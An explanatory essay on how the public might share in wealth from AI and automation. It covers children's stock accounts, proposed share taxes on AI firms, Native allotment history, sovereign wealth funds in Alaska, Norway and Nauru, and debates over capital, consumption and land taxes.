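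At first the children's accounts could not hold shares in single companies, and the Federal Register shows that the law bars even funds limited to one industry. In September 2026 the Treasury made an exception for shares that donors give, as long as the child keeps them for at least five years. Donors have to give the shares through a charity, according to Lake (2026), in *Gwynne Shotwell's $300 million SpaceX pledge to Trump Accounts*. Shotwell, SpaceX's president, pledged about 2 million shares. Musk then promised one SpaceX share to every child in America during 2027, which would cost about $10.7 billion, as Brady (2026) calculates in *Billionaires are giving your kid stock. Should you say thank you?*

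The five-year rule protects the gift from a parent who wants to sell it, but it also stops a family from selling when the company is in trouble. Brady points out that parents cannot refuse a particular company's shares, even if conflict-of-interest rules at work forbid the family to hold them. At 5%, a share worth $148 would in any case bring in about $7 a year.

Crosby and Sims (2026) are more suspicious in *Beware of AI billionaires bearing gifts*. They calculate that Musk would give up about 1% of his wealth and avoid about $2.5 billion in capital gains tax, on top of a tax deduction. They also quote the Treasury's explanation that donors hope families will "feel that they have a stake in the fate of the corporation". A company that wanted to build an unpopular data centre could give shares to the children living nearby. Poor children would still own more than before, but the donor would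 choose which company's shares they received and, within limits, which areas the recipients came from.

Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a fund that it says will work only for the public benefit. Citizens would not own these shares. Brady notes that the fund is a company, not a registered charity, so Anthropic's leaders can decide how to use the money.

Taxing companies in shares would raise far more than gifts would. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* that large companies pay 2.5% of their market value in shares each year into a national fund, which would distribute money and shares to every adult. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026 goes much further, with a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock, according to *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*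 (Cappelletti, 2026). The shares would go into a public fund worth nearly $7 trillion.

McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, reports an estimate that the fund would at first pay everyone $1,000 a year. The arithmetic holds, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each American. If the companies paid the tax by issuing new shares, they would have to double the number in existence, which would halve every existing shareholder's stake. Russian directors used the same kind of dilution against small shareholders, but here the public would gain. Part of the loss would fall on workers whose pension funds hold AI shares. Investors might also pay less for shares in any new industry they expected Congress to tax the same way.

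James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, campaigned for an "AI dividend". He claimed that under the plan every citizen would own a piece of the AI companies (Knight, 2026, *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an "AI Dividend" at the Center*). This could mean shares in their own name or only a right to payments from a fund. People could sell their shares, but they would depend on Congress to continue the payments.

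### What happens when people can sell, and when they can't

Suppose a woman has a $50,000 stake that pays 5%, or $2,500 a year. Her car breaks down, she owes rent, and the only buyer she can find quickly offers $20,000. That is only eight years of the income she would give up. If she puts the money in the bank at 5% and keeps withdrawing $2,500 a year, it lasts about ten and a half years. The buyer earns 12.5% a year on the price paid.

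She might still be right to sell if the alternative is eviction, but she may need only $5,000. If a public lender advanced that much at 5% and kept her dividends as repayment, she would clear the debt in a little over two years and still own the whole stake. Few poor people have ever had access to such a lender.

The United States has tried limits on selling assets with two groups of Native people. Under the Dawes Act of 1887, officials broke up reservations that tribes held in common and assigned plots to individuals, often 160 acres for the head of a family. The tribes already owned this land, and the government opened much of what was left to settlers. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell or mortgage it and paid no property tax.

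In 1906 Congress allowed officials to end the trust early for owners they judged competent. From 1917 they issued full titles to thousands of people, many of whom had not asked for them. Owners with full title owed property tax, and many had hardly any cash. Some sold their land cheaply, some lost it to lenders or tax collectors, and swindlers cheated others. In Oklahoma, courts appointed guardians for Native children, and some guardians sold the children's land for their own profit.

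By 1934, when Congress ended the policy, Native people had lost about 27 million acres this way, roughly two-thirds of the land allotted to individuals, and much more as "surplus" land. The trust protected people's plots while it lasted, but when it ended most owners were no richer than before and could not borrow on fair terms.

Land still in trust in 1934 has stayed there, which has caused other problems. Owners could not easily borrow against it, and each generation of heirs divided its ownership further. In a 1987 case the Supreme Court described a 40-acre tract worth $8,000 that had 439 owners. It brought in $1,080 a year, and a third of the owners each got less than five cents of that. The government spent an estimated $17,560 a year administering the tract. The government also kept poor accounts of the rents it collected for owners, and in 2009 it agreed to pay $3.4 billion to settle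 a lawsuit over them.

The economists Terry Anderson and Dean Lueck found in *Land Tenure and Agricultural Productivity on Indian Reservations* (1992) that individually owned trust land produced 30 to 40% less per acre than land with full title. Some of that gap may exist because buyers took the best land first. Even if the restrictions on trust land caused the whole gap, a family that still owned a less productive farm was better off than one that had lost its farm for the price of a few months' food.

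### Shares that Alaska Natives cannot sell

In Alaska, Congress gave Native people shares in companies instead of plots of land. In 1971 it settled their land claims by transferring 44 million acres and $962.5 million to about 200 village corporations and a dozen regional ones. Roughly 80,000 people became shareholders, and most received 100 shares in a regional corporation and 100 in a village one. They could leave their shares to their heirs but could not sell them for 20 years. As 1991 approached, many feared that outsiders would buy up the shares and gain control of the land. Congress then extended the ban indefinitely but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it, and for decades afterwards none did.

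More than fifty years on, Alaska Natives still own the corporations and most of the land, whereas Native owners had lost two-thirds of the allotted land within fifty years of the Dawes Act. Other factors could matter too. For example, individual Alaska Natives did not owe property tax on the corporations' undeveloped land, and by the 1970s Native organisations were strong enough to lobby Congress. But the timing of the sales after 1906 suggests that the ban on selling explains much of the difference.

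The ban protected people's shares but did not make them valuable. Steve Colt, in *Alaska Natives and the "New Harpoon"* (2001), found that in their first twenty years the regional corporations lost about four-fifths of their original cash by running businesses. Several survived by selling their tax losses to profitable companies, which Congress allowed for a few years in the 1980s. Others later made money from oil, minerals and federal contracts. The law requires the regional corporations to share 70% of their timber and mineral income with one another, so those without oil also get some of the money. Even so, Arctic Slope, which has oil, has paid thousands of dollars to a typical shareholder in good years, while shareholders elsewhere have gone long periods with little or nothing.

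Shareholders who think their managers are wasting money can vote them out, but they can't sell their shares, and no outside investor can threaten to take over. Children born after 1971 received no shares unless they inherited some or the corporation issued new ones. Several corporations have issued shares to younger people, which reduces everyone else's dividend. If a corporation with 8,000 equal shareholders adds 4,000 of their descendants, each original shareholder's dividend falls by a third. Any scheme that gives capital to one generation will eventually either leave newcomers with nothing or reduce everyone else's holdings.

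### Which protection answers which loss

Households in the former communist countries lost their wealth in several different ways after 1991, and a rule that would have prevented one kind of loss often would have done nothing about the others:

| How people lost wealth | Feature that guards against it | What the feature costs |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation destroyed bank savings | Shares, or bonds whose value rises with prices | Share prices can fall steeply, and a state short of money may not honour its bonds |
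| People put vouchers into one firm that failed, or into a fraudulent fund | A broad index fund as the default, held by a supervised institution | Owners can't back a firm they know well, and have little say in any of them |
| Families short of cash sold cheaply | Limits on selling and borrowing | People can't use the money in an emergency or to start a business |
| Managers diluted shareholders, stripped firms or refused to record sales | Independent share registers and shareholder votes on new issues | Firms raise money more slowly, and the rules need honest courts |
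| Fund managers took large fees | A cap on fees | Managers have less money to spend on checking the firms they own |

The features also affect one another. A family that cannot sell its shares has no way out if managers start to strip the company's assets, so limits on selling make shareholder protection more important. An index fund that owned a small part of every company would reduce the damage any single dishonest manager could do, but it would still lose money when dishonesty was widespread, as in the Czech Republic in the mid-1990s.

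Lenders can get around a ban on selling by advancing cash in return for a promise of all future dividends. Altman proposed that courts refuse to enforce such deals, since a lender who cannot sue will not lend much. Some people would still find an illegal lender and pay more, as Russia's reformers had feared with vouchers. Fewer people would need either kind of lender if the government paid a small cash income alongside the stake.

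The American newborn accounts have most of the features in the table, but they relax the limit on withdrawals at 18. An 18-year-old with $2,400 who wants to buy a motorbike could pay an extra $240, plus any income tax, and spend the rest. That charge is a weak deterrent for someone with no wage or other savings, at an age when few people are thinking about the next sixty years.

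## Keeping capital in public funds and paying out the income

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned pool of investments, usually shares, bonds and property. The state either pays out the income in cash or spends it on services. Citizens hold no shares of their own in the fund, so an 18-year-old has none to sell to pay overdue rent. A child born next year can get the same payment as everyone else without anybody issuing new shares, though more people then divide the same income.

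When a public fund holds the capital, the main danger comes from politicians. Russian households sold their vouchers individually, but a parliament can empty a fund with a single vote. Politicians can also stop the payments, put the money into projects that win votes, or pay friends high fees to manage it. Alaska, Norway and the Pacific island of Nauru all built funds from mineral wealth, with very different results.

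### Alaska's yearly dividend

Alaska's voters created the Alaska Permanent Fund in 1976, shortly before oil began to flow through the state's new pipeline. The state constitution requires at least a quarter of mineral royalties to go into the fund. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Committed to Alaskans*, the fund held $87.9 billion at the end of July 2026, or about $119,000 for each resident.

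The money sits in two accounts. Alaska's constitution forbids spending the principal, which stood at $59.4 billion before unrealised gains. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource* explains that investment income goes into an earnings reserve, which legislators can spend by a simple majority. A state law limits the yearly draw to 5% of the fund's average value over five earlier years, which reduces the effect of jumps in share prices on the draw. That average was $79.9 billion for the 2027 budget year, so the draw is $4.0 billion. Alaska has no state income tax or state-wide sales tax, and the draw supplies about two-thirds of its general revenue.

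Alaska's legislators decide each year how much of the draw goes to residents. In October 2026 the state began paying nearly 600,000 people a $1,000 dividend and another $200 towards energy costs, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The dividend came to about $600 million, or 15% of the draw. Most of the rest pays for schools, state police and other services. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, worth more than $3,000 now.

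For over thirty years, a formula in state law set Alaska's dividend, and the state transferred the money automatically. In 2016, after low oil prices had created a budget deficit, the legislature approved an estimated transfer of $1.362 billion under the formula, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half of it. Residents received $1,022 each, about half what they had expected, according to the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State* (2017). A state senator and two former legislators sued and lost. The court held that Alaska's constitution does not let the state reserve income for one purpose in advance, so the legislature has to approve the dividend every year and the governor can veto it.

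Keithley (2026) argues in *Once you see the math on this, you can't unsee it* that since 2018 legislators have mostly closed deficits by withholding dividends due under the formula. Keithley, who campaigns against this practice, calculates that it takes two and a half times as large a share of income from middle-income households as from the richest fifth. Each person's dividend is cut by the same amount, so a cut of $1,000 per person takes 5% of the income of a family of four with $80,000, but 2% if the family has $200,000.

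Legislators have also often failed to protect the principal from inflation. A formula sets how much to move each year from the spendable account to the protected one, but the legislature has to approve the transfer. It approved nothing in seven of the past twelve years, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026). Skipping the transfer does not take money out of the fund, but it leaves more that a simple majority can spend. The fund's trustees want a constitutional amendment that would merge the accounts and protect all of the money.

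### Norway's spending rule

Norway's fund, the largest in the world, is worth about $2.3 trillion, according to Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026). That is about $410,000 for each resident. The state puts its net income from oil and gas into the fund. Norway's *Government Pension Fund Act* allows withdrawals only for the national budget and only after a vote in parliament, and it requires the managers to invest the whole fund abroad.

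Since 2001 Norwegian governments have aimed to spend, on average, no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. They estimated this return at 4% a year at first and lowered the estimate to 3% from the 2018 budget. Spending in 2026 is 2.7% of the fund, or 12.6% of the normal output of Norway's economy outside oil and gas, according to the Norwegian government's *The Revised National Budget* (2026). For 2027 the government has proposed spending 608.4 billion kroner, as Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026) reports. That is about $11,000 per resident, but the government doesn't pay it out to residents directly. The money helps to pay for hospitals, universities and pensions.

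Norway's fund is legally easier to spend than Alaska's, because the 3% limit is a political guideline and a majority in parliament could vote to spend everything. No Norwegian parliament has come close. One likely reason is that Norwegians still pay high taxes, so the fund covers only about a quarter of the budget and a bad year in the markets does not leave schools without money. Parties of the left and right have also kept to the guideline through many changes of government. Jay Hammond, the governor who introduced Alaska's dividend, hoped that a yearly cheque would give every resident a reason to guard the fund. The principal has survived, but the cheque was the easiest thing to cut.

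Investing abroad keeps Norwegian ministers from steering the fund's money to favoured firms at home. It also gives Norwegians part of the profits of AI companies in other countries. But foreign governments can freeze the money, as Western governments did with about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022.

### How Nauru's trust ran out

Nauru has about 10,000 people and once had rich deposits of phosphate, which farmers use as fertiliser. After independence in 1968 the government put part of the mining income into a trust that was supposed to support the islanders when the phosphate ran out. At its peak in the early 1990s the trust was worth an estimated A$1.3 billion, or about A$130,000 a person. A 3% payout could have given each islander roughly A$3,900 a year indefinitely.

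The trust bought hotels and office towers, including one of the tallest buildings in Melbourne, and put money into a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed within weeks in 1993. Nauruans paid no income tax, and as mining declined the government borrowed against the trust's property to cover its spending. By 2002 the trust was worth an estimated A$138 million, a fall of nearly 90%. Creditors took over its Australian buildings in 2004. The public rarely saw reliable accounts, so islanders who might have objected could not tell how much money had been lost.

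Nauru set up a new fund in 2015, and Australia and Taiwan also contributed to it. Donors have seats on its governing committee, and the government cannot withdraw anything for about two decades. These rules are stricter than Norway's, and probably need to be, because Nauru has already spent one fund.

| | Alaska | Norway | Nauru's first trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size per resident | About $119,000 | About $410,000 | About A$130,000 at its peak |
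| Payout | Up to 5% of average value | About 3% of value | No effective limit |
| Who benefits | Residents in cash, and state services | Public services | The government's budget |
| Main protection | Constitution protects the principal | Agreement among parties, public accounts, investment abroad | Very little |

### How much of national income a fund could pay

If a fund pays out everything it earns, the size of the payment depends on two numbers:

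payout as a share of national income = fund's share of all capital × capital share of income

A fund that owned 20% of a country's capital would pay 7% of national income when the capital share is 35%, and 16% when it is 80%:

| Fund's share of all capital | Capital share 35% | Capital share 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.75% | 4% |
| 20% | 7% | 16% |
| 50% | 17.5% | 40% |

In a country with an income of $90,000 per person, the 20% fund would pay each person $6,300 a year in the first case and $14,400 in the second. Automation would more than double the payment as a share of income, even if the fund bought no more shares. The formula assumes that the fund earns the same return as other investors. It also slightly overstates the payout, because some of capital's income has to be spent on replacing worn-out machines.

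A fund that pays out everything also stops growing, so other investors overtake it. To keep its share of all capital, it can pay out only this fraction of its return:

fraction it can pay = 1 − growth of the capital stock ÷ return on capital

If capital earns 10% and the total stock grows by 3% a year, the fund can pay out 70% of its earnings and keep its share of capital constant. If capital earns 50% and the stock grows by 40%, it can pay out only 20%. A fund that owns 20% of capital, when capital receives 80% of national income, would then pay out 3.2% of national income instead of the 16% it earns. Paying out everything would reduce its share of capital from 20% to below 1% within ten years. The smaller payment, growing by 40% a year, would overtake the larger one in about five years, and citizens would need enough other income until then.

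Trammell and Patel point out that even full state ownership would not require central planning, because competing AI managers could run the firms and the state would only collect the profits. They see little economic reason to keep private ownership in an automated world. They think the main argument for it is political, since it spreads power over machines among many people.

### Basic income and free services

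A universal basic income and free public services can do without a fund, since a government can pay for both from each year's taxes. Trammell and Ho describe universal basic services as a welfare state like Norway's or Sweden's that also covers food and housing. What people could fall back on if the state stopped paying differs a good deal:

| | What guarantees it | If the state stops paying |
|---|---|---|
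| Basic income | A law, and the taxes collected each year | Payments end, and recipients have only what they saved |
| Free services | A law, a yearly budget, and state-owned buildings and equipment | Clinics and housing decline, but a later government can reopen them |
| Public fund | A law, and the capital in the fund | Payments end, but the capital can still pay a later generation |
| Individually owned stake | Property law and the courts | Companies go on paying dividends |

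In 2016 a veto halved the dividend paid to Alaska's residents, but the money stayed in the fund's earnings reserve. If the dividend had been a basic income paid from a yearly tax, and Alaska had cut that tax, no money would have been left over. The fund has this advantage only if politicians leave the capital alone afterwards.

Free services protect people against price rises better than cash does. A family with a right to a flat still has the flat if land triples in price, while a family with $15,000 a year for rent would have to move. Nobody can sell a right to hospital treatment, borrow against it or lose it to a swindler. But people have to take what the state provides, and a government can let services get worse a little each year without a vote that anyone would notice. A waiting list that grows from two months to four is much harder to see than a cut in a cash payment from $1,000 to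 $500.

Paying everyone a basic income equal to a quarter of the average income would cost a quarter of national income, roughly what all levels of government in the United States now collect in tax. A rich automated economy might be able to fund that, but not by taxing wages.

### The case for a global tax on capital

Trammell and Patel want governments to agree on a heavy worldwide tax on capital, with rates that rise with the owner's wealth. They think this is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality once capital can produce without workers. They accept that the tax would slow growth much more than capital taxes do today. When growth comes mainly from better technology, lower saving barely changes the long-run growth rate, but when it comes from machines building machines, every dollar spent rather than reinvested slows growth.

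Suppose capital earns 20% a year, owners reinvest 80% of what they keep, and people without capital spend everything they receive from the tax. National income starts at 100:

| Tax on capital income | Yearly growth | Paid to non-owners at the start | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.4% | 10 | 147 | 2,173 |
| 50% | 8% | 50 | 233 | 1,086 |

The higher tax pays non-owners more for about 28 years, and after that the lower tax pays them more. *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, treats the taxation of self-expanding AI systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a lake. The right rate depends on how much people value income now compared with income later, and someone who has just lost her wage cannot wait 28 years. A public fund could ease the conflict between present and future income by reinvesting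 part of the revenue, so that the money kept growing under public ownership.

Owners could also move their capital abroad. Under full automation, a robot factory would no longer need skilled workers nearby, so it could go almost anywhere, including international waters or space. Governments have disciplined tax havens before. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported accounts held by Americans, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. Trammell and Patel doubt that such threats would keep working. Tax havens are weak today because they have few people, but a haven that attracted most of the world's machines could outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it. Trammell and Patel place some hope in AI systems that could monitor an international agreement and detect cheating quickly.

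### Why critics think workers would pay

Albrecht objects that a capital tax would hurt workers for as long as there are workers, even if every country adopted it, because savers can avoid the tax by not saving. Suppose machines earn 10% a year, half of which goes to replacing worn-out ones, and savers insist on keeping the other 5%. If the state takes half of the profit left after replacement, machines have to earn 15% to leave savers with 5%, so owners let the stock of machines shrink until the remaining ones are scarce enough to earn that much.

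With a Cobb-Douglas production function, the stock of capital would fall by 46% and wages by about 20%. The tax would raise about 9% of the economy's original output, but workers would lose wages equal to 13% of that output, so they would end up poorer even if they received all of the revenue. Capital shrinks even more when machines can replace workers more easily. Albrecht therefore argues that the features Trammell and Patel rely on to predict inequality also undermine their remedy.

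The example assumes that savers will never accept less than 5%, which is doubtful. People also save for retirement, for their children or because they have more money than they want to spend, and some of them would go on saving at 3%. The adjustment would also take many years, and until it was complete most of the tax would fall on owners. Under full automation the objection is much weaker, since people without capital would have little or no wage to lose. The difficult period comes before that, when machines have taken many jobs but a heavy capital tax could still lower the pay of people who have kept theirs.

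### Taxing spending, inheritances and natural resources

Albrecht notes, following the economist Basil Halperin, that governments could tax consumption or land. A flat tax on spending, with the revenue shared equally, does not penalize saving, because savers pay the same rate whenever they spend the money. Korinek and Lockwood think consumption taxes could become the main source of revenue as AI displaces workers, but expect them to become inadequate later, when AI systems absorb a growing share of output. If people consume 30% of national income, a tax that takes half of all spending raises 15% of national income. If they consume 5%, it raises 2.5%. A wealthy owner who reinvests everything would pay almost nothing and keep all the control that comes with ownership.

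Inheritance taxes probably discourage saving less than other taxes on capital do. Trammell and Patel cite research showing that about half of what people leave to their heirs is money they had meant to spend before they died. They suggest taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones. But the state collects the tax only once a generation. A fortune growing by 9% a year recovers from a 40% tax in six years, and if medicine let people live much longer, the state might wait a century to collect anything.

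A tax on land and other natural resources avoids the two main problems with taxing capital, because owners cannot move an oilfield abroad and taxing land does not reduce the amount of it. But the tax cannot exceed the rent, since nobody would want to own an oilfield that earned $100 a year in rent and was taxed $110. Natural resources earn about 5% of world income, so a resource tax could raise at most about that much, or $4,500 a person in a country with an income of $90,000 a head. City land would add something, because people pay to live near one another. The limit would rise if solar panels and factories made land scarce, though Trammell and Patel think that could take a long time.

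### The advice that Gorbachev did not take

Russia could once have paid for public services largely from land and resources, because the Soviet state owned nearly all of them. *An Open Letter to Mikhail Gorbachev* (Tideman, Vickrey and colleagues, 1990), dated 7 November 1990, urged him to keep land and resources in public ownership. Its thirty signatories were economists and other experts, most of them American, and included the Nobel laureates Franco Modigliani, Robert Solow and James Tobin, as well as William Vickrey, who won the prize later. The signatories welcomed free trade and private enterprise but warned against letting private owners collect the rent of land. Under their proposal, households and firms would keep the land they were using and pay the local government its rental value every year. They could sell their buildings, and the buyer would take over the rent.

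The signatories gave several reasons not to sell the land outright. Selling so much at once would depress the price, people without savings or credit could not bid, and speculators would profit from reselling. Buyers would also pay less because they feared what a future government might do. If a plot earns 100 roubles a year, a buyer who wants a 5% return will pay 2,000 roubles for it, but one who fears confiscation and wants 25% will pay only 400. At that price, the state gives up all future rent for a sum equal to four years' rent. The signatories also argued that future citizens have a better claim to future rent than the people alive at the time of the sale.

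The voucher auctions valued all of Russian industry at less than a hundredth of the Russian stock market's 2005 value, which supports the argument about price.

Annual land rent would also have offset some of the luck in who gained most from the free transfer of flats. At the prices Yemtsov cites, a small flat in central Moscow was worth about $64,000 more than one of the same size in Magadan, mostly because of its location. At 5% of that difference, the Moscow family would have owed about $3,200 a year more in land rent. But many people living in such flats were pensioners without the cash to pay, so the city would have had to let the debt build up until someone sold or inherited the flat.

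In Russia, the economist Dmitry Lvov argued for something similar, with rent from natural resources supplying roughly 70% of the state budget. *Russia and the Post-Soviet Rent Opportunity*, a page by supporters of land taxes, describes his campaign in the 1990s and early 2000s. It also reports that the American economist Mason Gaffney told a Russian parliamentary hearing in 1999 that the country should tax land instead of work and capital, and could share out the proceeds as Alaska did. The page does not settle whether the Russian state of the 1990s could have collected the money.

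There are good reasons to doubt it. Prices rose so fast in 1992 that a rent set in January would have lost most of its value by December unless officials kept revising it. Many large firms paid their taxes late or in goods. Managers powerful enough to get cheap shares would presumably have fought just as hard for low rents.

Russia later adopted part of this approach. The state still owns the minerals in the ground, and from 2002 it taxed oil production much more effectively. In 2004 it set up a fund for some of the proceeds, and part of that fund became the National Wealth Fund, which paid households no dividend. The National Wealth Fund's cash and gold fell from about $113 billion before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 to less than half that by 2025, mostly because the government used them to cover its wartime deficits.

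### Public funds proposed for the age of AI

President Trump ordered officials in February 2025 to plan an American sovereign wealth fund. That August the government took about 10% of the chip maker Intel, using grants it had already promised the company. In September Senator Mark Kelly proposed an "AI Horizon Fund" that AI companies would pay into. Kelly wanted the money for retraining and infrastructure, so his proposal would be closer to an ordinary tax than to a fund that holds capital.

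In March 2025, three months before he became president of South Korea, Lee Jae-myung suggested that people might not need to pay so much tax if the country produced a company like the chip designer Nvidia and the public owned 30% of it. If that company's profits came to 5% of national income, the public stake would bring in 1.5% of national income. His government has since launched a fund of 150 trillion won (about $100 billion) for AI, chips and other industries, but its main purpose is to speed up those industries rather than to pay households.

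In October 2025 Anthropic published ideas for coping with severe job losses, including national funds with stakes in AI and taxes on tokens, the units of text in which AI companies measure usage. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. It left governments and companies to work out how to finance the fund, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would give up much until that was settled.

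The Sanders bill does settle it, with a one-time tax payable in shares. Its fund of nearly $7 trillion would equal about 4% of American household wealth. By the formula above, that would yield about 1.4% of national income at today's capital share and 3.2% at an 80% share. An American fund as large as Norway's relative to the national economy would need about $150 trillion, more than twenty times as much. Altman's older idea of taking 2.5% of large companies' value in shares each year would build a stake more gradually. If a public fund kept all of those shares, it would own about 20% of the companies after nine years.

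A fund that held only AI companies would do badly if most of the gains from AI went to those companies' customers, as happened with electricity. Norway's fund avoids that risk by owning small stakes in thousands of companies in many industries. It also holds no more than 10% of the voting shares in any listed company, so Norwegian ministers do not run the firms it depends on.

An American fund could not copy all of this, because investing only abroad would exclude many of the most valuable AI companies. If it invested at home, the government would be regulating companies whose profits paid its citizens' dividends. Suppose the fund owned half of an AI developer that earned $20 billion a year, and safety officials wanted to delay its new model by six months. If the delay cost the company a quarter of that year's profit, the fund would lose $2.5 billion, or about $7 for each American. That is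 a small loss, but if the company earned a hundred times as much, the same decision would cost each American more than $700.
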